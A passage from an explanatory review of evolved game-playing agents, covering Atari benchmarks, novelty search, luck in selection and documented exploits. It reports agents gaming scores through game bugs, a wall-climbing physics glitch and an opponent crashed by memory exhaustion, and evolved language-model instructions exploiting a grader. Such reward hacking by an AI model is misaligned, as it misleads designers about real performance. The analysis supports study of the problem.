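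The definition of human-level play also varies. Wilson and colleagues compare their evolved programs with professional game testers, who scored 22,736 on *Kung-Fu Master*. The programs averaged 57,400, about two and a half times as much, but this is still below the human record that Hausknecht and colleagues used.

### Policies that barely use the screen

Hausknecht and colleagues included the random-number input as a check on memorisation. Their version of the Atari emulator was deterministic, so the same button presses always led to the same game. The random numbers also came in the same order every time. A network could therefore use them to time its button presses, and evolution could select a fixed sequence that happened to work.

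Evolved networks often scored well with noise as their input. On *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road and earns a point for each crossing, NEAT scored 30.0 with noise and 30.8 when its input included the cars. On *Video Pinball*, it scored 426,194 with noise, more than seven times the human record and well above the 253,986 it scored with objects as input. Networks fed noise had the best evolved score on seven of the 61 games, compared with five for networks fed the actual screen.

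Information about the game did help on average. NEAT's standardised score fell from 0.67 when its input was the game's objects to 0.09 when its input was noise. On *Pong*, where the player has to meet a moving ball, its game score fell from 15.2 points to −16. But a high score on one game is weak evidence that the network was reacting to anything in that game.

Later experimenters made memorisation harder. Such et al. and Chrabaszcz et al. began each episode with a random number of idle steps, and Wilson et al. made the emulator repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. Under these conditions, a fixed sequence of precisely timed moves fails, but a policy that does nearly the same thing all the time still works.

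The programs evolved by Wilson and colleagues are easy to check because people can read them. Each one is a graph of at most 40 simple operations, such as adding, comparing or averaging, applied to the red, green and blue values of the screen. The search keeps one parent, makes nine mutated copies, and replaces the parent when a copy scores at least as well. On *Kung-Fu Master* it found a program that alternates between a crouching punch and a step to the side, and mostly picks the punch because of the average value of one colour channel. Crouching avoids about half the bullets, and the punch hits enemies as they arrive. One of the researchers repeated the punch by hand and scored higher than with normal play.

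An even simpler early program for *Centipede* pressed down, left and fire together on every frame, whatever was on the screen. This sent the player to the bottom left corner, where few enemies come, and kept it shooting. Later programs dodged enemies that came close, but most went back to the corner afterwards.

Wilson and colleagues explain that evolution selects policies by their total score over an episode, so a single action that is good on average can outrank a more varied policy that sometimes makes mistakes. They found the simplicity of some programs disconcerting and doubted that such agents had learned about the game. In *Boxing*, however, the evolved program followed its opponent, trapped it against the ropes and kept jabbing, which it could not have done without using the screen. The method could therefore evolve responsive behaviour in a game where nothing simpler scored as well.

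Very small networks can play some games well. Tupper and Neshatian, in *Evolving Neural Network Agents to Play Atari Games with Compact State Representations*, used NEAT to evolve agents for 14 games. The agents' inputs were a short list of values from the console's memory, such as the positions of the ball and the player. Agents matched or beat expert human scores in four games: *Video Pinball*, *Boxing*, *Bowling* and *Freeway*. The best *Freeway* network had one hidden node. The best *Bowling* network had none, so each of its outputs was a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a fixed function.

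*Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2019) used game images instead of labelled memory values. A separate program, the encoder, built a dictionary of image fragments during training. The dictionary started empty, and when its fragments could not account for an image, the encoder stored what was left over as a new fragment. The policy network, which chose the actions, received only a string of ones and zeros recording which fragments were present. It had between 6 and 18 neurons, depending on the number of actions in the game, and on several games it scored about as well as networks a hundred times larger. Those neuron counts exclude the encoder, but some Atari games need only a very small policy network when a separate program processes the images.

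### Seaquest and Enduro

The search can get stuck on a simple policy that scores well enough to keep it from finding a better one. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy vessels for points, and has to surface for air before the oxygen runs out. Most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs produced an agent that dives to the bottom, shoots left and right, occasionally hits something, and soon runs out of oxygen.

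Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got the same result with the Salimans algorithm. Their median score reached 960 early in training and stayed there. One of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs with that algorithm also scored exactly 960 in all 30 of its test episodes, so it had probably found the same dive.

Coming up for air would let the submarine score for much longer, but selection doesn't favour it because the dive is a local optimum. Suppose that a submarine on the sea bed scores 10 points a second and has 60 seconds of air, for a total of 600. If a mutation makes it head upwards after 40 seconds but stop short of the surface, it scores only 400 and still suffocates. If a mutation sends it up for five seconds and down again, it loses 50 points and gains nothing. Only a submarine that goes all the way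 to the surface, refills and returns to shooting can beat 600, and a small change to the weights is unlikely to produce all of that at once.

Longer training does not always help much. When Such et al. ran their genetic algorithm for six billion frames instead of one billion, its score on *Frostbite* rose from 4,536 to 6,220, but its score on *Seaquest* rose only from 798 to 850.

In the racing game *Enduro*, the player has to overtake other cars. The driver evolved by Chrabaszcz and colleagues keeps to the middle of the road and accelerates. When it hits a car in front, it bounces back and accelerates again. All six of the longer runs, across both algorithms, ended with average scores between 58 and 115. Human testers score about 310, and the best DQN variant listed by Wilson and colleagues scores 2,077. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that such policies are hard for the algorithms to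 leave because they are easy to find and score far more than random play, so most small changes make them worse.

Gradient-based methods also get stuck. A3C finished *Enduro* with a negative score and did poorly on *Seaquest*. This is partly because of how the game awards points, which will hinder any method that always moves toward the higher score nearby.

### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive when the changes that most reliably raise the score also make the goal harder to reach. The standard example, described by Such and colleagues, is a maze that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed to test evolutionary search. A robot scores higher the smaller its straight-line distance to the exit, but the maze has dead ends that come close to the exit and are blocked from it by a wall.

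A maze might have a dead end 3 steps from the exit, on the wrong side of a wall, so that a robot there must first go back to a point 12 steps from the exit to find the real route. If fitness is minus the distance to the exit at the end of the episode, a robot that stays at the dead end scores −3, one that turns round and gets halfway out scores −7, and one that reaches the start of the real route scores −12. Selection therefore discards the second and third robots in favour of those that stay at the wall, even though each is closer than the one before to a policy that solves the maze.

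A robot at the exit scores 0, the highest possible value, so the proxy correctly ranks the designer's preferred outcome as best, but it misdirects the search on the way there. This differs from the failure in the coin-in-the-corridor case, where the highest-scoring policy was not what the designer wanted.

Such and colleagues rebuilt the maze so that the network's input was an 84-by-84-pixel image of it from above, and trained networks of over four million weights on it. The genetic algorithm ended up in one of the dead ends, and the evolution strategy did worse. DQN ended up in the same dead end as the genetic algorithm, while A2C, a close relative of A3C, got stuck somewhere else. The researchers had given the two gradient-based methods, DQN and A2C, a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal instead of a single final score. This gave the networks more information, but all of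 it came from the same misleading distance.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's answer was to stop rewarding closeness. In novelty search, the program ranks networks by how different their behaviour is from what earlier and current networks have done. The designer first chooses a description of behaviour. In the maze this can be the place where the robot ends up. The program keeps an archive of past descriptions and calculates the novelty of a network as

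N = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k,

where d₁ to d_k are the distances from its description to the k most similar ones in the archive and the current population. Such and colleagues used k = 25 and gave each network a 1 per cent chance of entering the archive.

Suppose most of the population is at the end of the dead-end passage. A robot there has 25 neighbours within half a step, so its novelty is at most 0.5. A robot that turned round and stopped 4 steps from the others has a novelty of about 4, so the program copies it, although it is further from the exit. After enough robots have stopped there, that place is no longer novel either, and only robots that go beyond it have an advantage. Eventually one of them reaches the exit. In the image version of the maze, the genetic algorithm found the exit when it selected for novelty, and did significantly better than when it selected for closeness to the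 exit.

Conti and colleagues combined this idea with the evolution strategy. Their versions replace the score in its update with a mixture of score and novelty:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ [w·F_i + (1 − w)·N_i] ε_i,

where F_i is the score of mutation i and N_i its novelty, both converted to ranks so that neither swamps the other. The value of w separates the methods:

- With w = 1 this is the ordinary evolution strategy, ES.
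- With w = 0 the search ignores the score. This is NS-ES.
- With w = ½ score and novelty count equally. This is NSR-ES.
- In NSRA-ES, w starts at 1. The program lowers it while the score is not improving and raises it again when the score improves.

The three new versions also keep several central networks instead of one. In each round the program picks one of them to update, and the more novel ones are more likely to be picked. If one gets stuck in a trap, the program then rewards the others for going elsewhere.

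In the first experiment, a simulated humanoid had to walk, and its behaviour was described by where it ended up. On open ground, ES earned the most reward, but NS-ES also learned to walk without ever using the reward, since a humanoid that falls over at once cannot end up anywhere new. The second experiment placed a small three-walled enclosure in front of the starting point and rewarded forward distance. ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. NSRA-ES also walked in, but it gave novelty more weight once progress stopped, got out, and ended with the highest reward of the four methods.

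On twelve Atari games the results were more mixed. These are the median scores over five runs for eight of the games:

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Q*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Gravitar | 1,129 | 528 | 733 | 1,141 |
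| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ES stalled early on five of the twelve games, including the first four in the table, and NSR-ES scored higher on all five. On the other seven, the extra exploration never raised the score and usually lowered it. NSRA-ES beat ES on eight of the twelve. It scored only 960 on *Seaquest* because w changed once every 50 generations, which was too slow for a run of 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues changed w every ten generations, NSRA-ES did as well as NSR-ES on that game.

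The largest improvement was on *Frostbite*, where NSRA-ES scored ten times as much as ES. But random search, which samples many networks and keeps the best, had reached 1,164 on that game in the experiments of Such and colleagues, three times what ES achieved by raising the score in small steps. NS-ES, which ignores the score and rewards only novelty, reached just 250, so the gain came from using score and novelty together.

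### Can a search do without an objective?

The maze results support the advice in the title of Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper on novelty search, *Abandoning Objectives*, but the Atari results mostly don't. Across Conti and colleagues' twelve games, searching for novelty alone beat the ordinary evolution strategy (ES) on *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*, tied with it at zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and lost on the other nine. On *Seaquest*, the submarine came up for air in all five runs, which solved the problem that had stopped ES. But the score was less than a tenth higher than ES's, because the search didn't favour hitting more fish. NSR-ES, which used both novelty and the score, more than doubled ES's score.

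NS-ES also uses the game score to choose its final network, although the score does not guide its search. During the run, it keeps a copy of the network with the highest average score so far, and it returns that network at the end.

The designer has to choose how to describe behaviour, and that choice matters just as much. In the corridor game, if the description is the square where the agent ends up, novelty search will spread agents over all the squares, including the exit, regardless of what the coin is worth. If the description is the number of coins collected, an agent that walks straight to the exit looks the same as one that stands still, since both have collected none. The search would not favour it, and would instead produce agents that collect every possible number of coins.

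For Atari, Conti and colleagues described an agent's behaviour by recording the console's 128 bytes of memory at every step of the episode. These bytes hold such things as the positions of the player and the enemies, so the description was far more informative than the pixels the network received. They present the results as a test of what is possible with a good description, and hope that later systems will learn descriptions from the screen. They measured the distance between two episodes by adding up the differences at each step, without correcting for length, so longer episodes tended to count as more novel. They kept this bias because they found it useful overall, though in some games longer episodes were not associated with better play.

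In *Seaquest* the bias may have mattered a great deal. A submarine that comes up for air lives longer, and a longer episode counts as more novel. The search that ignored the score may therefore have partly rewarded survival indirectly, much as a designer would have done by hand. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of novelty itself.

Quality-diversity methods look for a collection of policies that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Conti and colleagues count NSR-ES and NSRA-ES as simple examples. A better-known method, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells, for example by a walking robot's speed and height, and keeps the highest-scoring policy found for each cell. A slow policy can therefore survive without beating a fast one, and may later lead to a better policy.

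Go-Explore, a later method from several of the same researchers, applies a similar idea to situations within a game. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there, so it doesn't have to get through a long and difficult opening by luck again. It scored tens of thousands of points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where all four of Conti and colleagues' strategies scored zero. Here too, a designer has to decide which situations count as the same. The basic version treats two moments as the same if their screens match after being shrunk to a few coarse pixels.

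## What do evolved agents do when score and intention come apart?

The *Seaquest* submarine that never comes up for air plays badly and scores low. Other evolved agents score high without doing what their designers wanted. The documented cases have several causes. A game may give many points for something other than progress, or it may contain a bug. A test may follow a pattern that its designer never noticed, or an opponent's program may crash. When researchers replace the game with a neural network that predicts it, the predictions may be wrong in ways that raise the agent's score. Knowing the cause shows a designer what to change. For example, adjusting the points for killing a monster won't help if the problem is that an opponent runs out of memory.

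### Points for something other than progress

When the agent circles the coin in the corridor game, it is collecting points that the rules offer, so nothing has malfunctioned. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw mild versions of this when they watched their evolved agents play two Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, and a mother ship occasionally crosses the top of the screen. Their best agent hit the mother ship every time it appeared. In *Alien*, the player clears eggs from the corridors of a spaceship while aliens give chase. The evolved agent concentrated on picking up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where new aliens appear and killed them as they arrived. It could not detect when the invincibility ran out, so it was liable to still be standing there when that happened.

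Whether these are exploits is debatable. The games' designers put those points there on purpose, and a person trying for a high score might well do the same as the agents. Chrabaszcz and colleagues remark that such agents sometimes neglect the main aim of the game, but they base this on watching the agents play and did not measure how much further they would have got without the habit.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case from *NetHack*, a dungeon game in which the player has to bring an amulet from the bottom of a maze to the surface. Success is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for success would have nothing to learn from, much as every network scored zero or less on *Pitfall*. Designers therefore usually train agents on the game score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021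 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. These agents were not necessarily evolved, and the best-known case of this kind, a boat that circles for bonus targets in *CoastRunners*, came from gradient-based training. But a designer who evolves agents for *NetHack* would also need a substitute for the amulet, because success is so rare.

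An agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved for *Q\*bert* at first seemed to be another example. In this game, the player finishes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes until all of them have changed colour, while an enemy follows. The agent scored some points and then, instead of finishing the level, waited until the enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge of the pyramid. The enemy jumped after it and died, the agent scored points for the kill, and the cycle began again.

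In a preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained that the agent lost a life with each jump, but that the kill earned enough points to win an extra life. On that account, the game worked as its makers intended, and its scoring rules made the trade worthwhile. The published version of the paper instead explains that the agent had found a known bug. For some reason, the game does not count this death as a lost life, so the agent gave up nothing for the kill.

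The behaviour looks the same on screen under either explanation, but the difference matters for preventing it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If the first explanation had been right, ending the episode at the first lost life would have broken the cycle. With the bug, the game's own count of lives would not fall, so a rule based on that count would not end the episode. The agent could keep jumping until it reached the limit of 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames of play.

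### Bugs in the game

The same evolution strategy found another bug in *Q\*bert*, this one previously unknown. After the agent completes the first level by a particular sequence of moves, the game fails to advance to the next. The platforms blink, and the agent hops around in no obvious pattern and gains points rapidly until time runs out. Lehman and colleagues report a score of close to a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. The on-screen counter restarts after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times, and someone who looked only at the final screen might have seen nothing unusual.

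The fault has since appeared on an original Atari console, so it lies in the game rather than in the researchers' emulator. Lehman and colleagues add that even the developers of *Q\*bert*, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it, though people had played the game for decades.

The published average for this agent is misleading. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 episodes, with the same weights each time but up to 30 random idle steps at the start. The mean score was 263,242 and the standard deviation was 433,050. Since scores in this game don't go far below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that some very high scores pulled up the average. According to the preprint, the network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of the 30 episodes and got a low score in each of them.

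The 30 episodes averaged 263,242 points, for a total of about 7.9 million. If the 22 low-scoring episodes earned 5,000 points each, which is typical of the weaker agents in this experiment, they contributed 110,000 points and the other eight averaged about 973,000 each, which fits the description "close to 1 million". So roughly a quarter of the episodes supplied almost 99 per cent of the points. Scores split this way would have a standard deviation of about 430,000, which is consistent with the published figure. No episode scored near the mean, and the median was a low score.

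The bug was also rare across training runs in the paper's main comparison, where only one of six runs has an average score that needs the platform bug to explain it. The other two long runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, and three runs with the reimplemented Salimans algorithm averaged between 4,300 and 12,775. If a table listed only the best run for each game, the evolution strategy's score on *Q\*bert* would be a quarter of a million points, even though the policy fails in almost three out of four episodes.

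The trick survived selection despite being unreliable, because each mutated copy played only one episode. If a batch contains enough copies that trigger the bug a quarter of the time, some of them will often outrank a copy that always scores 15,000. The size of a million-point score had no special influence on the search, because this algorithm uses only the order of the scores. With 50 selected mutations, the best one receives about 8 per cent of the total weight, so one lucky episode would move the central network only a little. For the behaviour to last, mutated copies had to keep triggering the bug and ranking near the top.

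Whether this is a failure depends on what the experimenter wanted. If the aim was only to get the highest possible *Q\*bert* score, it is a success. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues were using Atari games to compare how well algorithms learn to play, and this score is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would do in the other seven games, or even on the second level of *Q\*bert*.

Robots in the video game NERO exploited a bug that affected movement, not scoring. The player might reward them for approaching an enemy. The training exercises begin with one stationary gun turret and later add walls, so that the robots have to learn to go round obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the vertical walls and over the top. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine the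 developers had used to build NERO.

The reward here was reasonable. The player wanted the robots to reach the enemy, and they did. The player also wanted them to go around the wall, but had no reason to reward that separately, since a wall normally stops things from going through or over it. The game's physics should have made them go around, but it had a fault. After the developers fixed it, the robots learned to walk around walls, and Stanley and colleagues show them getting through a maze without a built-in pathfinding program.

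This case also differs from the platform bug because the robots exploited it "consistently". A wiggle is a small, repetitive movement that many networks could produce, and even a partial climb might bring a robot closer to its target. The *Q\*bert* agent had to finish a level in a specific order before it gained anything from the bug. Agents may find a bug in every run if it is easy to reach and pays off gradually, but in only a few runs, or never, if it needs a long, exact sequence.

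### Patterns in the test

A game can be free of bugs and give points for the right decisions, yet still reward an agent that has not learned what the test was meant to teach. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew when it learns a new task. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks whose connections could change during their lifetimes. The program showed each network a series of objects, several times each, and rewarded it for eating food and punished it for eating poison. An apple might be food and a mushroom poison, but the program reassigned these roles at random in every generation, so evolution could not build the answers into the weights. A network would have to learn which objects were safe and remember them.

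Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could hardly have been recognising mushrooms. The researchers eventually noticed that the program always alternated food and poison. The reward for one object showed which kind it was, and the next object was always the other kind, so the networks did not need to look at it.

Such a pattern can strongly favour the wrong network. Suppose there are two kinds of food and two kinds of poison, and the network sees 20 objects that alternate between food and poison. A network that learns the kinds has to guess the first time it meets each of the four, and even if it then remembers them perfectly, it gets 18 decisions right on average. A network that follows the alternation has to guess only once, at the start, and gets 19.5 right on average. Selection would favour it even over a perfect learner,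 and it is also much simpler to build by random mutation.

If the program shuffles the order, the learner still gets 18 right, but the alternating network drops to about 10, no better than chance. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune solved the problem by shuffling the order, without having to change the rewards. The fitness function had counted correct decisions from the start, as they intended, but in the original test a correct decision was not evidence of learning.

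The Atari networks that scored well with random numbers as their input belong in the same group, since a memorised series of button presses could earn a good score without any information from the screen. In both experiments, the researchers could not detect this from the score alone. They found out by checking what the network used as input, either by examining its connections or by replacing the screen with noise.

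### An opponent that runs out of memory

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, played on a board without edges. Most students wrote conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network won many of its games by immediately playing a move extremely far from all the other pieces.

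This was easy for the network because its outputs passed through an exponential function, which let it produce coordinates over a very wide range. An input of 3 gives about 20, while an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million, so a fairly small change in the weights could shift a move from the middle of the board to far beyond any sensible position.

The opposing programs enlarged the board they held in memory whenever a move fell outside it. If a program stores the board as a rectangle, a move 10,000 squares across and 10,000 up requires 100 million squares. At one byte per square, that is 100 megabytes, more memory than most desktop computers had in 1997. A move a million squares away in both directions would need a million megabytes. The opponents ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

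This move is worthless in tic-tac-toe itself, and against a program that stored only the occupied squares it would have wasted the network's turn. But the tournament counted a forfeit as a win, and the network's designer judged it by its wins. Any fitness function that counts wins depends on who the opponents are. This was also true of Blondie24's, although its opponents were other networks from its own population, all running inside the same program. The tic-tac-toe opponents were separate programs by different students, but enough of them handled the infinite board in the same way for a single trick to defeat them.

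### A simulator that is itself a neural network

In all these cases, people had written the game and the rules by hand. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) replaced a level of *Doom* with a neural network that had learned to imitate it. In this level, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. An agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 episodes.

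Their system has three parts:

1. One network compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
2. Another network, the world model, learns from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the agent's action. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die.
3. The controller chooses the actions. It has only 1,088 weights, and an evolution strategy (CMA-ES) selects them.

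Once the world model is trained, it can replace the game. It predicts what follows each of the controller's actions, and the controller reacts to the prediction as if it were a real frame. Ha and Schmidhuber call this training inside a dream. In their early experiments, evolution produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some episodes. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. In the real game, the controller's movements can't prevent or extinguish fireballs.

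Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The world model had learned from random play, so it was likely to be wrong about situations that random play seldom reached, and a controller selected for survival could end up in them. The controller also received the world model's internal state as part of its input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. The controller could therefore respond to something like the variable that decides whether a monster in *Doom* is about to fire, which a human player cannot see.

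They made the dream harder to exploit by making it less predictable. The world model gives probabilities for several possible next moments, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. In the usual method, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing. At τ = 1 the chance stays at 10 per cent, and at τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16 per cent. At τ = 0.1 it falls to about three in ten billion, so the monster will almost never fire.

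Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers in dreams at five temperatures, then tested them in the real game for 100 episodes. The table gives the mean number of steps survived ± the standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
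| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controller trained in the dream with the lowest temperature survived for almost the full 2,100 steps there, but for only 193 in the real game. That is no better than acting at random, which scored 210. Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse, but the gap is small compared with the spread of the scores. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 did less than half as well in its dream but survived for 1,092 steps in the real game, compared with the best score of 820 on the public leaderboard at the time. At τ = 1.30, the dream was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game varied much less from one episode to the next.

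Each temperature in the table is in effect a different game, so the table does not show that a high dream score is bad in itself. Surviving for 900 steps under heavy, erratic fire may take more skill than surviving for 2,000 steps when nobody shoots. A designer who saw only the dream scores could not tell which came from the harder game.

The low-temperature failures also differ from the controller that put out fireballs. At τ = 0.1 the monsters do not fire whatever the agent does, so practically every controller gets full marks and selection cannot distinguish between them. The controller never faced the task, so its score does not come from exploiting a loophole, whereas the early controller moved in a particular way that stopped fireballs which would otherwise have come. Both cases would appear in the table as a large gap between the two scores, and someone had to watch the dream to tell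 them apart.

Raising the temperature helped a great deal, but Ha and Schmidhuber treat it as a setting to tune, and in the table 1.15 works better than either 1.00 or 1.30. This is visible only from the scores in the last column. Although the dream was meant to replace the real game, they still had to go back to the game to choose a good dream.

### How common are exploits?

Dharna and colleagues divide their cases into those with a flawed objective and those with a weakness in the environment, but the two are not always easy to separate. In one example, agents in a *StarCraft II* task learned to run outside the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently, and the agents collected the reward. Dharna and colleagues class this as a weakness in the environment because the researchers repaired the boundary.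 They say the same behaviour would have counted as a flawed objective if the researchers had instead added a penalty for leaving the area.

The famous stories about exploits cannot show how often evolution produces them. Lehman and colleagues collected theirs by writing to mailing lists for researchers in the field, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. People who evolve networks are likely to remember the robots that climbed walls, and nobody had a reason to send in a fitness function that worked as planned. The collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of task, but it contains no count of the experiments that went smoothly. The rate is therefore unknown, since the 90 stories might come from a few hundred experiments or from a hundred thousand.

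Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the number and variety of the anecdotes suggest that surprise is common in the field. They have long experience of evolving things and may well be right, but a hand-picked sample can't establish it. They propose a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised. Dharna and colleagues' sequel presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, and extends the evidence to other ways of training. But it too is a hand-picked sample, with no count of the experiments it was drawn from.

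By contrast, an estimate of how often exploits occur would probably be too low if it were based on ordinary research papers. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. For example, Stanley and colleagues' 2006 paper on NERO describes robots dodging gunfire and finding their way through a maze, but not the wiggle that took earlier robots over the walls.

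The individual accounts also vary in quality. The report of the platform bug in *Q\*bert* includes scores, videos and published code, and the bug also works on the original console. The story of the tic-tac-toe tournament appeared in print about twenty years after the event, without figures. Good documentation does not guarantee a correct explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had the network and the recordings when they wrote that the jumping agent was earning back its lives, but they still had to correct that explanation.

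Their experiment gives a rough idea of how common exploits were across games, though not across training runs. The main comparison covers eight games, with six long runs for each, and they trained more agents while testing other settings. They describe agents that exploited bugs in one of the eight games and agents that hunted for bonuses in two. In *Seaquest* and *Enduro*, most runs got stuck on a poor policy. In *Breakout*, the best agent dug a hole through one side of the wall and sent the ball behind it, as skilled players do. So they report exploits in a minority of the games, even if bonus-hunting counts. But they picked out behaviour they found interesting and did not check every agent against a fixed definition, so they could easily have missed an exploit that looked like ordinary play.

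## Are the best-scoring agents skilled or lucky?

Agents can also score high by luck. In the one episode that counts towards selection, an enemy may appear in a convenient place or a ball may bounce the right way. A program that picks the top scorer out of hundreds tends to pick a network that is both good and lucky, so the winning score usually overstates how well the network plays. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

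### How much of a lead is luck?

In a simple model, a network's score in one episode is the sum of skill and luck. Skill is the network's average score over unlimited episodes, and luck is how far the episode's score falls above or below that average. Across the candidates, skill has a standard deviation of σ_s around the population mean. Luck has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_l. The model assumes that skill and luck are normally distributed and independent of each other.

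To estimate the skill of a network that scored above the mean, credit it with a fixed fraction b of its lead, so that the estimate is mean + b × (score − mean). The best value of b leaves an error that has no connection with the score, since otherwise the score could still improve the estimate. Skill and score have a covariance of σ_s², because skill is all they share, and the score has a variance of σ_s² + σ_l². The covariance between the error and the score is therefore σ_s² − b(σ_s² + σ_l²), which is zero when b = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_l²). With normal distributions, zero covariance means complete independence, so the estimate is right on average at every score:

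E[skill | score] = mean + σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_l²) × (score − mean).

Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, even when no agent exploits anything. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

Suppose that σ_s and σ_l are both 100 points and that 800 candidates play one episode each. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 141. The highest of 800 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 450 points above the mean. Skill accounts for half the variance, so only about 225 of those points are skill. The rest are luck, which will usually disappear when the network plays again and which its offspring do not inherit.

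If each candidate plays 30 episodes and the program averages the scores, the standard deviation of luck falls to 100/√30, or about 18. The winner then scores only about 325 points above the mean, but about 310 of those points come from skill, so it is a better network than the higher-scoring winner picked from single episodes. Finding it takes 24,000 episodes instead of 800.

The problem gets worse as the candidates become more alike. With σ_s at 20 and σ_l still at 100, the best of 800 single-episode scores is about 325 points above the mean, and only about 12 of those points come from skill. If all the networks were identical, the best score would still be about 320 points above the mean. The highest score recorded across generations will therefore keep rising for a while even if the networks have stopped improving.

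### Luck in measured scores

Playing one finished network many times measures luck directly, because its weights stay the same. Chrabaszcz and colleagues played each of their Atari networks 30 times. Their best *Breakout* network averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158. The three long runs with the same algorithm averaged 105.7, 80 and 12.7, so the best network's scores varied more between episodes than the averages did between runs. As on *Q\*bert*, a few very good episodes must have supplied much of the average. From some starting conditions, the network lost quickly and scored only a few points.

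One of their *Pong* runs ended with an average score of −9.8 and a standard deviation of 18.6. The score in *Pong* is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21. Eight wins by 21–0 and 22 losses by 0–21 give these two figures, and no set of scores with this average could be more spread out. So in every game the network almost certainly either won without conceding a point or lost without scoring one. By the same arithmetic, the run that averaged 11.2 won 23 of its 30 games and lost seven. Either network could score 21 in a single training episode, and selection could not then have distinguished it from a network that wins every time.

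These luck distributions look nothing like bell curves, so the formula is only a rough guide for such games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also don't compare the retest scores with the training scores used to select the agents.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, made that comparison for programs that evolve the written instructions given to a language model rather than its weights. In each round, a new set of instructions replaces the old one if it scores higher on a set of tasks. Over 16 runs with two such methods, the scores used for selection rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When they tested the same instructions eight more times per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. In a separate experiment, the candidates did include better instructions, but selection on a single attempt picked the better of two 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than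 chance.

Some methods in Zeng and colleagues' study produced large gains, and most of these came from exploits. Adding one sentence to the original instructions typically recovered 90 per cent of the gain. The sentence usually exploited the grading, for example by telling the model to use the only answer format the grader accepted. After the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Noise had hidden the small improvements, but an exploit that worked on nearly every task produced a gain large enough to stand out. Noisy selection can therefore favour exploits over real progress, at least when the exploits produce larger gains.

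*Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes a milder case, in which NEAT evolved arrangements of small language models that write code. Each generation used only 25 problems, so one lucky correct answer added four percentage points to a candidate's fitness. Scores fell by 5 to 7 per cent when the researchers averaged five runs, and the arrangement that did best on retesting did not come from the search with the highest reported fitness. The researchers recommend averaging three to five runs per candidate.

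### More episodes or more generations?

Averaging several plays is the standard advice for noisy games, and Risi and Togelius give it too. But those episodes could instead have gone to other candidates or further generations. Under the model with σ_s = σ_l = 100, some ways of choosing one network compare as follows, with both leads in points above the population mean:

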